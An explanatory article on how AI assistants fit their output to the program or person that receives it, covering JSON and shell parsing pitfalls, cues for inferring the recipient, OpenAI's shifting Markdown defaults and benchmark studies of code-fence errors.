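# Writing for the parser: how AI assistants fit their output to the program or person that receives it

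## Who or what receives a model's output

A large language model is a program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to reply to requests that people type. The person may read the reply directly on a screen, but very often a program receives it first. For example, a booking system may extract a date from the reply, a coding tool may run it as a command, or a web page may turn its asterisks into bold type. The person or program that first receives the output is its recipient. Recipients differ greatly in how they handle details such as a stray comma, so text that suits one can make another stop or do the wrong thing.

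### How a model writes

Models write in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end token or hits a length limit.

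Nothing in this loop checks that brackets match. A model that starts its reply with a curly brace nine times in ten will sometimes start with "Here" or "Sure" instead. The risk of an error also grows with the length of the reply. If each token independently has a 99.9% chance of respecting the required format, a 200-token reply has no format errors with probability 0.999^200, or about 82%. Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it explains how a model can look very reliable token by token and still spoil a fair share of whole documents. Developers can change the loop through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema.

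A model's input usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages. In one example from OpenAI's guide to Structured Outputs, a feature that fixes the format of replies, the system prompt is an instruction to extract the event information. The user's message is one sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday. The reply must give the developer's program a name, a date and a list of participants.

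In a chat app, the company behind the app collects the message and displays the reply, normally with formatting. The science fair request goes through an API (application programming interface) instead. A developer's program sends the request and gets back a string of text. The developer decides what happens to the string, and the program may show it to a customer, save it in a database or execute it.

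### JSON, Markdown and tool calls

JSON is the usual text format for passing data between programs. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) is the internet standard for it. A JSON value is a string in double quotes, a number, true or false, null, an array (an ordered list in square brackets) or an object (name and value pairs in curly brackets). A complete JSON text is exactly one such value with nothing around it except whitespace. Under the standard, a program that writes JSON must follow the grammar strictly, though a parser may accept extensions to it.

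JSON Schema is a standard way to state which fields, types and values a JSON object must have. In the schemas in OpenAI's guide, a `required` list names the fields that must appear, and setting `additionalProperties` to false forbids any others. Output that parses and meets its schema is schema-valid, even if its content is wrong. OpenAI's older "JSON mode" guarantees that output is valid JSON, but not that it meets a schema.

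John Gruber released Markdown in 2004, with help from Aaron Swartz, and based it on the habits of people writing email and Usenet posts, such as using asterisks for emphasis and hyphens for lists. According to *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024), Gruber wanted a Markdown document to be readable before any program formats it. Code goes between fences, which are lines of at least three backticks or tildes, and a parser treats everything between them as literal text.

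A tool call is model output that names a function and its arguments, such as a database query for a customer's orders. A program runs the function and usually returns the result to the model as more text.

### The recipients

A person reading raw text, in a terminal or a plain email, is the most forgiving recipient. Unrendered asterisks are a nuisance, but a missing bracket hardly matters because people can guess from context and ask when the guess fails. They also like things that a program doesn't need, such as an introductory line or a currency sign.

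People often read a model's output through a renderer, a program that turns markup such as Markdown into a formatted page. A Markdown renderer never rejects its input, because under MacFarlane's specification any sequence of characters is a valid document. If the model forgets to close a code fence, the rest of the document appears as code. A reader can usually see what happened. But Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, point out that agents and code extractors now read the same Markdown without a person checking it, and that a document can have the right content but a broken structure, typically where one fenced block contains another.

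A data parser turns text into a data structure, and it rejects or misreads text that breaks its rules. Some parsers are stricter than others, depending on who wrote them. Replying to Steen (2009) in *decimals without integer part in JSON source text*, Mark S. Miller explained that the designers of JavaScript's built-in JSON parser deliberately made it reject anything that is not JSON. The test collection at seriot.ch (2016) says that parsers commonly accept a trailing comma, as in `[123,]`, although the grammar does not allow one. A model's habitual formatting error can therefore go unnoticed for months and then cause failures when a developer switches to a stricter parser.

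A shell is a program that runs the text it receives as commands on Unix-like systems. The Open Group's shell standard (2024) requires it to execute each complete command before parsing the next one. A syntax error on line five therefore stops a script after the first four lines have already moved or deleted files. Python, by contrast, parses a whole file before running any of it. Unless the writer quotes them, the shell also gives special meaning to many ordinary characters, including the dollar sign, ampersand, apostrophe, parentheses and space.

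Coding assistants often send their work to a patch applier, a program that takes a description of changes to a file and makes them. Each block of changes, or hunk, carries a line number and a few unchanged lines of context. Models are bad at counting lines, so it matters how the applier handles a wrong number. According to GNU's *Find Inexact Matches*, the `patch` program first tries the given line, then scans forward and backward for matching context. If it finds none, it tries again without the first and last context lines, and by default once more without the outer two at each end. A hunk that still fits nowhere goes into a reject file. The search usually works, but the manual warns that a hunk applied far from its stated line may be in the wrong place. According to *git-apply(1)*, the equivalent command in the version-control system git by default refuses the whole patch if any hunk fails,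 and leaves the files unchanged.

The last kind of recipient is another model, which might summarise the first model's report, grade it or carry out its plan. It handles loose formatting about as well as a person does. Like a person, it also infers what the text leaves unclear, and a wrong inference produces no error message unless somebody has built in a check. If the model has tools, it may act on that inference. It can also mistake a sentence in the report for an instruction.

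### One invoice, written three ways

Take an invoice for 1,249.50 dollars, due on 3 March. A person who asks about it would be happy with this:

> Here's the summary you asked for: the total is $1,249.50, due on 3 March.

A program that expects JSON needs something like this, assuming that the year is 2027:

```json
{"total": 1249.50, "currency": "USD", "due": "2027-03-03"}
```

And a shell command that schedules the payment, with an invented program name, might be:

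```sh
schedule-payment --amount 1249.50 --currency USD --due 2027-03-03
```

A thousands separator helps people read a large number, but in JSON a comma separates values. If the model writes `{"total": 1,249.50}`, the parser reads 1 as the total, then rejects the text because 249.50 is not a quoted field name. In a list of amounts the result is worse, since `[1,249.50]` is valid JSON for two numbers, 1 and 249.5, and the parser accepts it without an error. Putting the figure in quotation marks gets it past the parser, but the next piece of code still has to convert the string to a number. Python's `float` function raises an error if the string has a thousands separator, as a course page from the University of Vermont shows with `'1,000'`. According to MDN's *parseFloat()*, JavaScript's `parseFloat` reads the longest valid number at the start of the string and ignores the rest, so "1,249.50"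 becomes 1.

A currency sign tells a human reader which currency an amount is in, but it can cause errors when a program receives the amount. A JSON value cannot begin with a dollar sign, so `{"total": $1249.50}` fails to parse, and `parseFloat` returns NaN ("not a number") for "$1,249.50". The shell raises no error, because it reads `$1` as the script's first argument and substitutes that argument's value before the payment program starts. If the script had no arguments, `--amount $1,249.50` reaches the program as `,249.50`. If its first argument was `march.pdf`, the amount becomes `march.pdf,249.50`. Double quotes do not prevent this, because the shell still expands dollar signs inside them. Single quotes do, but the payment program then receives `$1,249.50` and has to parse the sign and comma.

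The main problem with the date is the missing year, which anyone reading "3 March" fills in without noticing. JSON has no date type, so a date is sent as a string, and "3 March" is a valid string. The parser accepts it, and the failure comes later, when another function looks for a year and either raises an error or fills in a default. The shell splits `--due 3 March` at the spaces, so the option gets "3" and "March" becomes an unexpected argument.

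A preamble is conversational text before the requested content. "Here's the summary you asked for" is polite when a person is reading, but if it comes before a JSON object, the parser rejects the whole output at the letter H, even if the object itself is correct. A code fence around the object has the same effect. A shell reads the first word of a line as the name of a command, so given "Here is the command:", it looks for a program called `Here` and doesn't find one. Under The Open Group's standard, the script may then stop or continue, and if it continues, it may well run the payment command below correctly. "Here's the command:" is more dangerous because the apostrophe opens a quotation, and the shell treats everything up to the next apostrophe as quoted text, including the payment command.

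### Three kinds of failure

These accidents, and most of the others that befall model output on its way to a recipient, sort into three kinds.

1. The output does not parse. The JSON object with a comma in its total is one case. A reply that reaches its length limit before the closing bracket is another, and OpenAI's guide tells developers to plan for it. These failures are annoying and comparatively cheap, because the program knows about them straight away. The example in Debian's *json.rst*, a copy of Python's documentation, shows an error message with the line, column and character where parsing broke down. A developer can send that message back to the model and ask for another attempt.

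2. The output parses as something unintended. Here belong the list with two numbers in place of one, the one-dollar invoice, the amount that lost its first digit in the shell and the hunk in the wrong part of a file. Often no error appears at all. Repeated field names are a less obvious case. Suppose a model writes "total" in an object, thinks better of the figure and writes "total" again. Bray notes that many implementations report only the last pair, others raise an error and some return every pair, so the sum that the customer pays depends on the library.

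3. The output parses correctly and its content is wrong. If the model swaps two digits and writes 1294.50, the object is still schema-valid, and neither the parser nor the schema can catch the mistake. The science fair has the same weakness: OpenAI's example schema requires the date to be a string, and "Saturday" is as good a string as "Friday". This is wrong but valid output, and finding it takes a comparison with the original invoice or sentence.

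Which of the first two failures occurs depends on the recipient as much as on the text. The string "1,249.50" raises an error in Python, while in JavaScript `parseFloat` returns 1 and the stricter `Number` returns NaN. A tolerant recipient avoids a retry if it interprets the text correctly, but otherwise it hides a failure that would have been visible. Tolerance is therefore reasonable in a chat window but a poor choice for a program that pays invoices.

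## How an assistant can tell what will receive its output

A model often has no direct information about whether its reply will go to a screen, a database or a shell. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that in API applications the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user apart from the developer, or how its messages relate to what such a user sees. The model has to infer the recipient from cues in the request, some of which are much more reliable than others.

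### Cues in the request, from strongest to weakest

A schema sent as a setting of the request is the best evidence of what will receive the output. According to Anthropic, developers attach one to a Claude request under `output_config.format`, while OpenAI and Google use the name `response_format`. Developers rarely supply a schema for a human reader, so if there is one, a parser will almost certainly receive the output first. The schema doesn't show where the output goes after that. The `summary` field of an invoice object may go into a web page that renders Markdown, a plain-text email or a database column, and its type in the schema is "string" in all three cases.

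A schema can also arrive as ordinary text. According to *Provider-Native Structured Output*, the Java library Spring AI by default appends the schema to the prompt, asks the model to follow it and parses the reply afterwards. Developers have to turn on an option to send the schema as a setting instead. A schema in a prompt looks much like one that somebody has pasted into a chat window to ask why it doesn't work, though the surrounding words usually show which it is. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to take schemas out of the prompt and use Structured Outputs, for better validation and accuracy. Doing so also gives the assistant a clearer signal of what will receive its output.

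An assistant can use tool definitions to tell what will receive its tool calls, but they are poor evidence of who or what will receive the rest of its output. When a model calls a function, it picks the recipient itself. In OpenAI's message format, an assistant message has an optional `recipient` field that holds the function's name. But many chat apps give the model a search tool, and a person still reads the answer that follows the search.

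The next clue is a system prompt that describes the display. The one that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps refers to "this web-based, mobile, or desktop chat interface", and a system message in OpenAI's voice products gives the current mode. The developer who writes such a description is the party most likely to have seen the display, but the description becomes outdated if the display changes and the developer doesn't update it. It can also be too broad. Anthropic's phrase covers three interfaces, and a wide table that looks fine on a desktop may be hard to read on a phone. People also copy commands from chat windows into terminals, so the display isn't always where the output ends up.

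An instruction such as "output only the command" is ambiguous about whether a program or a person will receive the output. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks for a basic HTML form, "just the form", with no Markdown formatting. The right reply is the bare form, without "Sure!" or a code fence, because the developer's program might insert it directly into a file. If the developer leaves out the words about Markdown, OpenAI prefers the reply with "Sure!" and the code fence, even though the request still includes "just the form". Yet in another example from the same document, "provide just the translation" is enough to indicate programmatic use. These cases are so similar that I would not expect a model or a person to distinguish them consistently.

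People also give this kind of instruction because they are tired of preambles or want to copy the result in one go. A bare answer usually suits them too, but it can leave out something they need. In another of OpenAI's examples, the task is to add type annotations to a Python function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it start from zero, so it returns zero for a list of positive numbers. If the developer has asked for the modified code only, the assistant should add the types, leave the bug alone and make no comment. In a chat, it should mention the bug. If a person asks for "just the code" and the model assumes that a program will receive its output, the person won't be told about the bug.

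An assistant can next look at earlier turns and examples. If its last six replies were bare JSON objects and drew no complaint, the seventh should probably be one too. An error message about an unexpected letter H at the start of the JSON is stronger evidence, because it almost certainly came from a parser trying to read the previous reply. Examples sometimes work where instructions fail. In *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer couldn't get tables by asking for them but got them back by adding a sample table to the prompt.

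Conversation history is misleading when the recipient changes partway through. Someone may refine a prompt by hand in a chat window and then copy the whole conversation, including its Markdown code fences, into a program. Developers can also send "assistant" messages that no model wrote, as OpenAI notes, so a series of messages in bare JSON may be a deliberate demonstration of the desired format or a leftover from another application.

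A mention of a script or pipe is weaker evidence that a program will receive the reply, because the program mentioned may have nothing to do with it. "I'm piping this into `jq`" (a command-line tool for JSON) is a clear sign that a program will. But someone who writes "My script pipes the invoices into `jq` and the totals come out wrong" is asking for help, and would probably like an explanation and a fenced code sample.

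The weakest cue is the absence of a system prompt. Chat apps normally have one, so its absence suggests an API call, which in turn suggests a program. Both inferences are unreliable. A developer trying out a new model may send requests without a system prompt and read the answers in a terminal, and a small chat app may not have one. OpenAI can also insert its own system messages without the developer knowing. Without other cues, OpenAI's rule in October 2025 was to assume an interactive setting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision of the Model Spec that August and list no change to this rule.

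### Terminals, web requests and flags

Programmers faced this problem long before language models, and they mostly avoided guessing from text. On Unix-like systems, a program can call `isatty` to find out whether its output goes to a terminal. The `ls` command, which lists files, prints several names per line in a terminal but one per line into a pipe, where another program will probably read them line by line. Many programs use the same test to decide whether to colour their text, since most parsers can't interpret colour codes.

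A program can use the operating system to check whether its output is going to a terminal, so the user doesn't have to specify this. The check only identifies the device, though, and a person may still be reading output sent through a pipe. If someone pipes the output of `ls --color=auto` to `less`, a program for scrolling through text, the colours disappear even though that person is looking at the result. An option such as `--color=always` overrides the check.

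The web relies on a declaration by the recipient. In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, a client can send a header like this:

```http
Accept: application/json, text/html;q=0.5
```

An HTTP client can send the header `Accept: application/json, text/html;q=0.5`, which means that it prefers JSON but will also take a web page, at half the weight. The server picks the best version it has and labels it with a `Content-Type` header, which the client can check before parsing anything. If the server has nothing suitable, it may return error 406 or send what it has anyway. This process, called content negotiation in the HTTP standard, works because the client has reliable information about what it can read.

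Model APIs have adopted part of the idea. Google's API used to have a setting named `response_mime_type`, after the type labels that HTTP uses. Google's *Interactions API* (2026) describes how a broader setting, `response_format`, replaced it. With both settings, the caller declares what it wants before the model writes anything.

Command-line coding agents use explicit flags. In its 2025 versions, Anthropic's Claude Code had an `--output-format json` option that printed a JSON object with the reply in one field and details such as a session identifier in others. Ordinary software built the object, so a script could parse it reliably. The reply field held whatever text the model had written, including any Markdown, so a developer who wanted only data there also had to ask the model for it.

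OpenAI once planned a setting to tell its models whether a person or a program would receive their output. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed interactive chat and programmatic use as different needs. A copy of the specification from that time, DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, includes a true-or-false setting named `interactive`, which OpenAI was then building support for. True, the default, meant Markdown, a chatty style and clarifying questions, while false meant minimal formatting and no chat. By October 2025, the only setting listed was a limit on length. OpenAI had kept the distinction between the two uses but not the `interactive` setting, which seems a pity because the setting would have removed much of the guesswork.

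### OpenAI's changing Markdown default

When the developer does not say what will receive the output, the vendor's default determines the format. Starting with o1-2024-12-17, released in December 2024, OpenAI told developers that its reasoning models would avoid Markdown in the API unless the first line of the developer message contained the words "Formatting re-enabled". The programmer Simon Willison quoted this rule in a blog post after seeing the later o3-mini print bullet characters instead of Markdown asterisks, which he had at first taken for a bug. The phrase did not always work. On the day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, the developer who opened the forum thread *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting* reported that both models still returned flat text.

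GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with the same default. It leaves out Markdown in the API "to preserve maximum compatibility" with developers whose applications may not render it, according to OpenAI's prompting guide, which the forum post *FYI* quotes. OpenAI suggested a few lines of prompt that were "largely successful" in bringing Markdown back. It said their effect can fade in a long conversation, and that repeating the instruction every three to five user messages helps.

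In *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, one developer wrote that neither the old phrase nor OpenAI's suggested lines produced Markdown consistently, and that this was the main thing keeping GPT-5 out of production. Another participant recommended asking for the answer in plain text and having a second model format it. An engineer who transcribes technical documents objected that a subscript carries meaning, which the second model can't restore once the first has converted it to plain text.

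The developer who started *The stupid decision to remove markdowns from the GPT-5 API's JSON response* had built a display in Microsoft Access that converted the model's Markdown to HTML. It still worked with older models, but GPT-5 sent plain text, and the developer needed a permanent ten-line system message to get the formatting back. The title shows how easily the format of a response can be confused with the format of the text inside it. The API's response was JSON, for a program, but it contained a string that a person would read through a renderer, and Markdown in that string would not have made the JSON invalid.

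One participant in the first thread posted what appeared to be a system message that OpenAI adds to API requests. It included a warning that the output "may need to be parsed by code" or shown in an app without support for special formatting, and an instruction to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless someone explicitly asked for them. Bullet lists were acceptable. This is one user's report, and a model can invent such a text when a user asks for its instructions. Still, the message fits the behaviour. It would also explain the apparent conflict with the Model Spec of October 2025, which calls for Markdown only when nothing else is specified. A participant in the Access developer's thread attributed the behaviour to training instead, and both explanations may be right.

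A few forum threads cannot show how many developers had trouble, and those whose plain-text displays improved had no reason to post. A default does little harm in either direction if a developer can reverse it with one line, but in most of these complaints the override was unreliable. The developers had asked for Markdown, some repeatedly, and got it only some of the time.

OpenAI's later guides no longer state the default. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* calls that model highly steerable on format and offers sample instructions for plain paragraphs. *Using GPT-5.6* gives advice on length and tone but no rule about Markdown. *Using GPT-6* gives the opposite warning, that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown, and says developers who want prose should ask for it. An application that relied on either default without requesting it could have broken when its developer moved to GPT-5,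 or again with GPT-6.

### A rule for doubtful cases

Sometimes the cues leave real doubt, and the model still has to write something. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a parser reads the text. Omit the markup when

*p* × (cost of breaking the parser) > (1 − *p*) × (cost to a human reader of having no markup).

Suppose the probability *p* that a program will receive the output is 0.2, and that breaking a parser does 10 units of harm while giving a person a plainer page does 1. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 with markup and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 without it, so the assistant should leave the markup out, even though a person is four times as likely to be reading. The two harms are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%.

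A cue matters because it changes *p*, the probability that a program will receive the output. If *p* starts at 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4. If the words "output only the command" are nine times as common in requests from programs as in requests from people, they raise the odds to 9 to 4, and *p* to about 0.69. A mention of a script might only double the odds, which would raise *p* to about 0.33.

The size of each loss matters just as much, and it varies more than the example suggests. If the program detects parse errors and retries automatically, the loss from a failure might be 2 instead of 10. The expected loss is then 0.4 with markup and 0.8 with plain text, so the markup can stay. For a long answer with several tables, the reader's loss from plain text might be 3, which also favours markup (2 against 2.4). But if a shell will run the text, the loss from a failure could be 1,000, and the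 break-even probability falls to about 0.1%.

The model can also treat some kinds of markup differently from others. A list marked with hyphens is readable without a renderer, which may be why the reported system message for GPT-5 allowed bullet lists but not tables. A code fence around a whole JSON object does little for a human reader and breaks a strict parser.

Estimating *p* is hard. OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 give no figures for how often a model infers the recipient correctly when nobody has stated it. A researcher could easily measure how models respond to a cue by sending the same task many times with only that cue changed, then counting the code fences, preambles and follow-up questions in the replies. To judge whether the response is right, the researcher would also need to know what share of real requests with that cue comes from programs. Even the companies that run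 the APIs often can't see what the developer does with the reply.

### Asking, separate channels and conflicting cues

Asking is usually a poor way to resolve doubt about formatting. If a parser is reading, the question breaks it, as a code fence would, and if a person is reading, they have to use a turn to answer it. For a single reply, asking "Shall I use Markdown?" is therefore worse than just using Markdown. OpenAI reserves clarifying questions for interactive settings and wants the assistant to go ahead in programmatic ones even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. Developers of unattended programs may need to tell GPT-6 Astra explicitly to go ahead without asking in such cases, since OpenAI reports that it is more likely than earlier models to ask where they would have made an assumption.

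An assistant can safely ask a question if questions have their own channel. In one of OpenAI's examples, a coding app's developer forbids plain-text replies and supplies two functions, one for answers and one for clarifying questions. When a user asks for more efficient code, the model calls the question function with "Are you thinking about time or space efficiency?", and the app can show that to the user instead of processing it as an answer.

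Explanations can have their own channel too. A developer who wants both a command and a comment can ask for two fields:

```json
{
  "command": "schedule-payment --amount 1249.50 --currency USD --due 2027-03-03",
  "note": "The invoice gives no year, so I used 2027."
}
```

The program takes the command from the first field and shows a person the second, ideally before it pays anyone.

For longer tasks, OpenAI's API can label each assistant message with a `phase`, either `commentary` for an intermediate update, such as "I'll check the invoice records first", or `final_answer` for the finished reply. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, applications can use these labels from GPT-5.4 onwards, though the API reference also mentions gpt-5.3-codex, an earlier coding model. A person watching the agent gets early signs of progress, and a program that checks the label can skip the commentary and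 take only the answer. A program that joins all the text it receives will still put the commentary in front of the JSON and fail.

The labels also matter when the conversation goes back to the model. If an application passes the identifier of the previous response, the API preserves the labels. If it resends the history itself, it must return every `phase` unchanged and add none to user messages. OpenAI warns that dropping the labels can degrade performance, presumably because an old progress update then looks like a finished answer. Its prompting advice also asks for a final answer that makes sense without the updates. Neither the labels nor this advice identifies the reader of the final answer, so a developer who needs bare JSON there should still send a schema.

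GPT-5.6 can write small JavaScript programs that call tools and process the results, and each program's output is separate from the message that follows. OpenAI tells developers to test both, because the program might return the right records while the message leaves out a required field or caveat. When several agents work together, people may also read text meant for another model. OpenAI notes that messages between GPT-6 agents can contain grammar or spacing errors, and suggests telling the agents that people may read them.

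Cues that appear to conflict sometimes describe different layers of the output. If a schema requires an object with a `summary` string and the system prompt asks for Markdown, the model can write Markdown inside the string, escaping line breaks and quotation marks with backslashes as JSON requires.

Sometimes instructions really do conflict, as when the system prompt is "Reply in Markdown" and the user writes "Just the JSON, I'm piping it into `jq`". Under OpenAI's rules, the developer's instruction outranks the user's, and a later instruction outranks an earlier one from the same source. That order makes sense here because the developer probably knows more about how the reply will be displayed. A JSON object in a code fence satisfies the developer's instruction and is easy for the user to copy. It would fail if the reply went straight into `jq`, so a developer who lets users pipe replies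 this way should say so in the system prompt. Without a system prompt, the user's sentence is the best evidence of where the output is going, and the model should send bare JSON. If the same sentence appears in a document the user has pasted in to be summarised, it has no authority under OpenAI's rules, and the reader is probably still a person who wants a summary.

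## How formatting meant for people breaks parsers

A chat window displays a code fence as a box, often with a copy button. But as the invoice example showed, a strict JSON parser rejects a correct object if it is wrapped in a code fence or follows introductory text.

### Why a correct object fails at the first character

Here is the invoice from earlier, in the form that many models give it:

````text
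```json
{"total": 1249.50, "currency": "USD", "due": "2027-03-03"}
```
````

Since Bray's standard allows only whitespace around the value, a parser works through the reply like this:

1. It skips any spaces, tabs and line breaks. There are none here.
2. It uses the next character to determine what kind of value is coming. A curly bracket means an object, for example, and a digit or minus sign means a number.
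3. The character is a backtick, which cannot start any JSON value, so the parser reports an error and stops. It never reaches the object on the second line.

Python's built-in JSON parser gives the same error, "Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)", for a reply that starts with "Here's the JSON you asked for", for an apology and for an empty reply. A developer who logs only the error can't tell which of these the model sent.

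Text after the object causes a different error. If the model adds "Let me know if you need anything else!" below the closing bracket, the parser reads the whole object correctly and then fails, because only whitespace may follow the value. Python raises an "Extra data" error instead of returning the object it has just built. A lower-level function, `raw_decode`, returns the object along with the position where it ended. A preamble that starts with a digit causes the same error. Given "3 invoices found:", the parser takes 3 as the complete value and stops at the letter i.

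### Right answers that a program could not use

Some models add a code fence every time. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o on maths problems. The small models answered questions from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from MATH, which is much harder. GPT-4o answered only the GSM8K questions. A reply counted as usable if the answer was right and the whole reply parsed as a JSON object with the fields `reasoning` and `answer`.

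The researchers first tried a simple prompt that asked for a JSON object with those two fields and did not mention Markdown. They then used AloLab, a program in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 studies a model's replies and rewrites the prompt three times. These are the results on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions:

| Model | Usable, simple prompt | Right answers found by a fallback parser, simple prompt | Usable, optimised prompt |
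|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | not reported | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | not reported | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.7% | 95.2% |

Gemma 2 and GPT-4o scored zero because they put their JSON in code fences. Telling them to output only the raw object, with no Markdown and no code block, fixed the problem. For Gemma 2, the first rewritten prompt with this instruction raised usable output from 0% to about 80% on a separate validation set.

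Galeone and colleagues also report that all four models scored 0% with no system prompt. The models received only a maths problem, with no request for JSON, and answered in prose, as most people would want. The score therefore shows nothing about how well they follow instructions.

The zeros under the simple prompt are more informative, but they depend on the strict parser as much as on the models. A model that has learned to write for chat windows could reasonably take "a JSON object" to include a fenced one. One line of Python removes the fence:

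````python
text = re.sub(r"^\s*```(?:json)?\s*\n|\n```\s*$", "", text)
````

The table suggests this line would have worked about as well as the optimiser. For both models that used fences, the fallback parser found slightly more right answers with the simple prompt than the optimised prompt delivered in usable form. That parser accepted an answer from any recognisable part of a reply, so a plain fence remover might do a little worse. But AloLab needed between 5,000 and 10,000 calls to the target model for five runs on one dataset. The researchers, who work at Alomana and built AloLab, argue that nobody writing a fixed prompt could have predicted Gemma's fences. That may be true of someone who never runs the model, but a developer would see the fences after reading one reply.

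GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The test also did not use constrained decoding, which would have blocked the opening backticks.

Asking a model to leave out code fences does not always work, either. *Less Is More* (2026) is a case study of a phone word game that used very small models, mainly Qwen3 0.6B. Most early replies had code fences, and roughly 20–30% still did after the developer added "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt. These figures are estimates from five days of development, and Qwen3 0.6B has less than a tenth as many parameters as the smallest model in the GSM8K test.

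### Mathematical notation inside JSON

LaTeX, another kind of formatting meant for people, also caused trouble on the MATH questions. The simple prompt suggested this notation, which renderers turn into typeset formulas. In LaTeX, `\frac{3}{4}` is three quarters and `\times` is a multiplication sign. These commands start with a backslash, as do escapes in JSON strings, where the backslash and the next character together stand for something else.

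Bray's JSON standard lists `\t` as the escape for a tab, so a parser that follows the standard accepts the string `"3 \times 4"` and returns a 3, a tab and "imes 4". Galeone and colleagues incorrectly describe this `\t` as an invalid escape that makes the parser reject the object. The parser also turns `\frac` into an invisible form-feed character followed by "rac", and `\boxed`, which marks a final answer, into a backspace and "oxed". A square root does cause an error, because `\s` is not a JSON escape. Whether the program gets an error or damaged text therefore depends on the command's first letter.

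Part of Llama's poor result may be due to the parser turning LaTeX backslashes into control characters. With the simple prompt, 47.4% of Llama's replies were valid JSON but only 8.5% were usable, so the grader accepted the answer in fewer than one in five valid objects. After the optimiser replaced LaTeX with plain notation such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`, valid replies rose to 77.9% and usable ones to 39.0%, or half of the valid objects. Llama did not become that much better at maths when the prompt changed, so some of its earlier answers were probably right before the parser corrupted them.

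In two of Qwen's five optimised runs on MATH, the model wrote `\\boxed{}`, which the grader did not recognise, and usable output fell almost to zero. A backslash in JSON has to be doubled, so if the text looked like this before parsing, Qwen had escaped it correctly and the grader was at fault. If the double backslash was still there after parsing, Qwen had doubled it once too often.

### A fence inside a fence

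Removing a fence from around JSON is safe because a JSON string can't contain a raw line break. The writer has to encode it as `\n`, so a line of three backticks can never be part of a valid object. But a Markdown file with code samples already has lines of three backticks, so if a model puts the whole file in a fence, the parser has to determine which line closes the outer fence.

Under MacFarlane's specification, a line closes a fenced block if it repeats the opening fence's character at least as many times as the opening fence does, with at most three spaces before and only spaces or tabs after. Until such a line appears, even a line that looks like the start of another block counts as literal text.

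Lee and Kang show what happens with a request from a public log of real conversations. The user wanted a four-slide presentation on bit masks as a Markdown file. Claude Opus 4.5 put the file in a fence of three backticks and used the same length for the C code inside it. Some of the 95 lines are enough to show the problem:

`````text
 1   ```markdown
 9   # Computer Bit Masks
15   ## What is a Bit Mask?
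19   ```c
     (C code)
23   ```
25   ### Common Uses:
     (the remaining slides)
95   ```
`````

- Line 1 opens a block, which the model intended for the whole file.
- Line 19 looks like the start of a C sample. Because of the letter after its backticks, it can't close the open block, so the parser treats it as text.
- Line 23 is a bare line of three backticks. The model evidently meant it to end the C sample, but it meets every condition for closing the block from line 1.
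- From line 25 onwards, the renderer formats the rest of the file as headings, lists and rules when it should display the source.
- Line 95 should have closed the file. No block is open by then, so it starts a new one, which runs to the end of the reply.

Claude's reply told the user to save the file as `slides.md`. A program that extracts the first code block gets lines 2 to 22, which end partway through the second slide. The result still looks like a plausible presentation, and there is no error message.

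The fix is to make the outer fence longer than any run of backticks inside it:

`````text
````markdown
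## What is a Bit Mask?

```c
(C code)
```

### Common Uses:
````
`````

If the outer fence has more backticks than any run inside the file, no inner line can close the block. Tildes around the file would also work, since backticks cannot close a block that tildes opened. Ordinary software can easily find the longest run of backticks in the finished file and add one. A model writes the opening fence first, so it has to anticipate what the file will contain.

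### How often fences break

Lee and Kang built their benchmark, LatentMD, around this mistake and gave its 4,179 prompts to nine models. The main part combines 180 programming tasks with four kinds of document and with an instruction to use an outer fence, an instruction not to use one, or no instruction about it. In 38.0% of the valid replies to this part, the content was right but the fences were broken.

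To count as right, a reply needed only two headings, a code block with the correct language label and, in some conditions, examples of raw Markdown. Nobody ran the code. When the researchers added a keyword check for whether the reply had completed the task, the figure fell to 33.1%.

The 38.0% also depends on the mix of instructions. The fences were wrong in 95.5% of replies when the prompt required an outer fence, and in 8.1% when it prohibited one and the model complied. With no instruction, 36.9% of replies had the right content but broken fences. That rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 78.2% for Gemma 3 27B, and the main difference was whether the model added an outer fence without being told to. Among replies where it did, 85.8% had the right content but broken fences, compared with 8.3% of the others.

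In a separate test closer to ordinary use, the researchers sent 248 requests from conversation logs to 16 models. They found that 1.97% of replies had broken fences, which is probably higher than in general traffic because every request was for a Markdown document likely to contain code. The rate was 17.5% when the model wrapped its reply in a fence and 0.77% when it didn't.

When the mistake occurs, a lenient renderer doesn't help. Lee and Kang passed the replies from the main test through four renderers. Even when the opening and closing fences balanced and the only fault was an outer fence that was too short, about 94% of the pages were visibly wrong. The renderers differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Code extractors failed to recover the intended code from at least 99.8% of these replies.

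Further experiments changed the fences themselves:

| Instruction in the prompt | Replies with correct fences |
|---|---|
| Backticks | 7.2% |
| Tildes | 37.0% |
| Outer fence of three characters | 10.3% |
| Outer fence of four | 32.4% |
| Outer fence of five | 28.4% |
| Backticks outside, tildes inside | 22.2% |
| Tildes outside, backticks inside | 35.3% |

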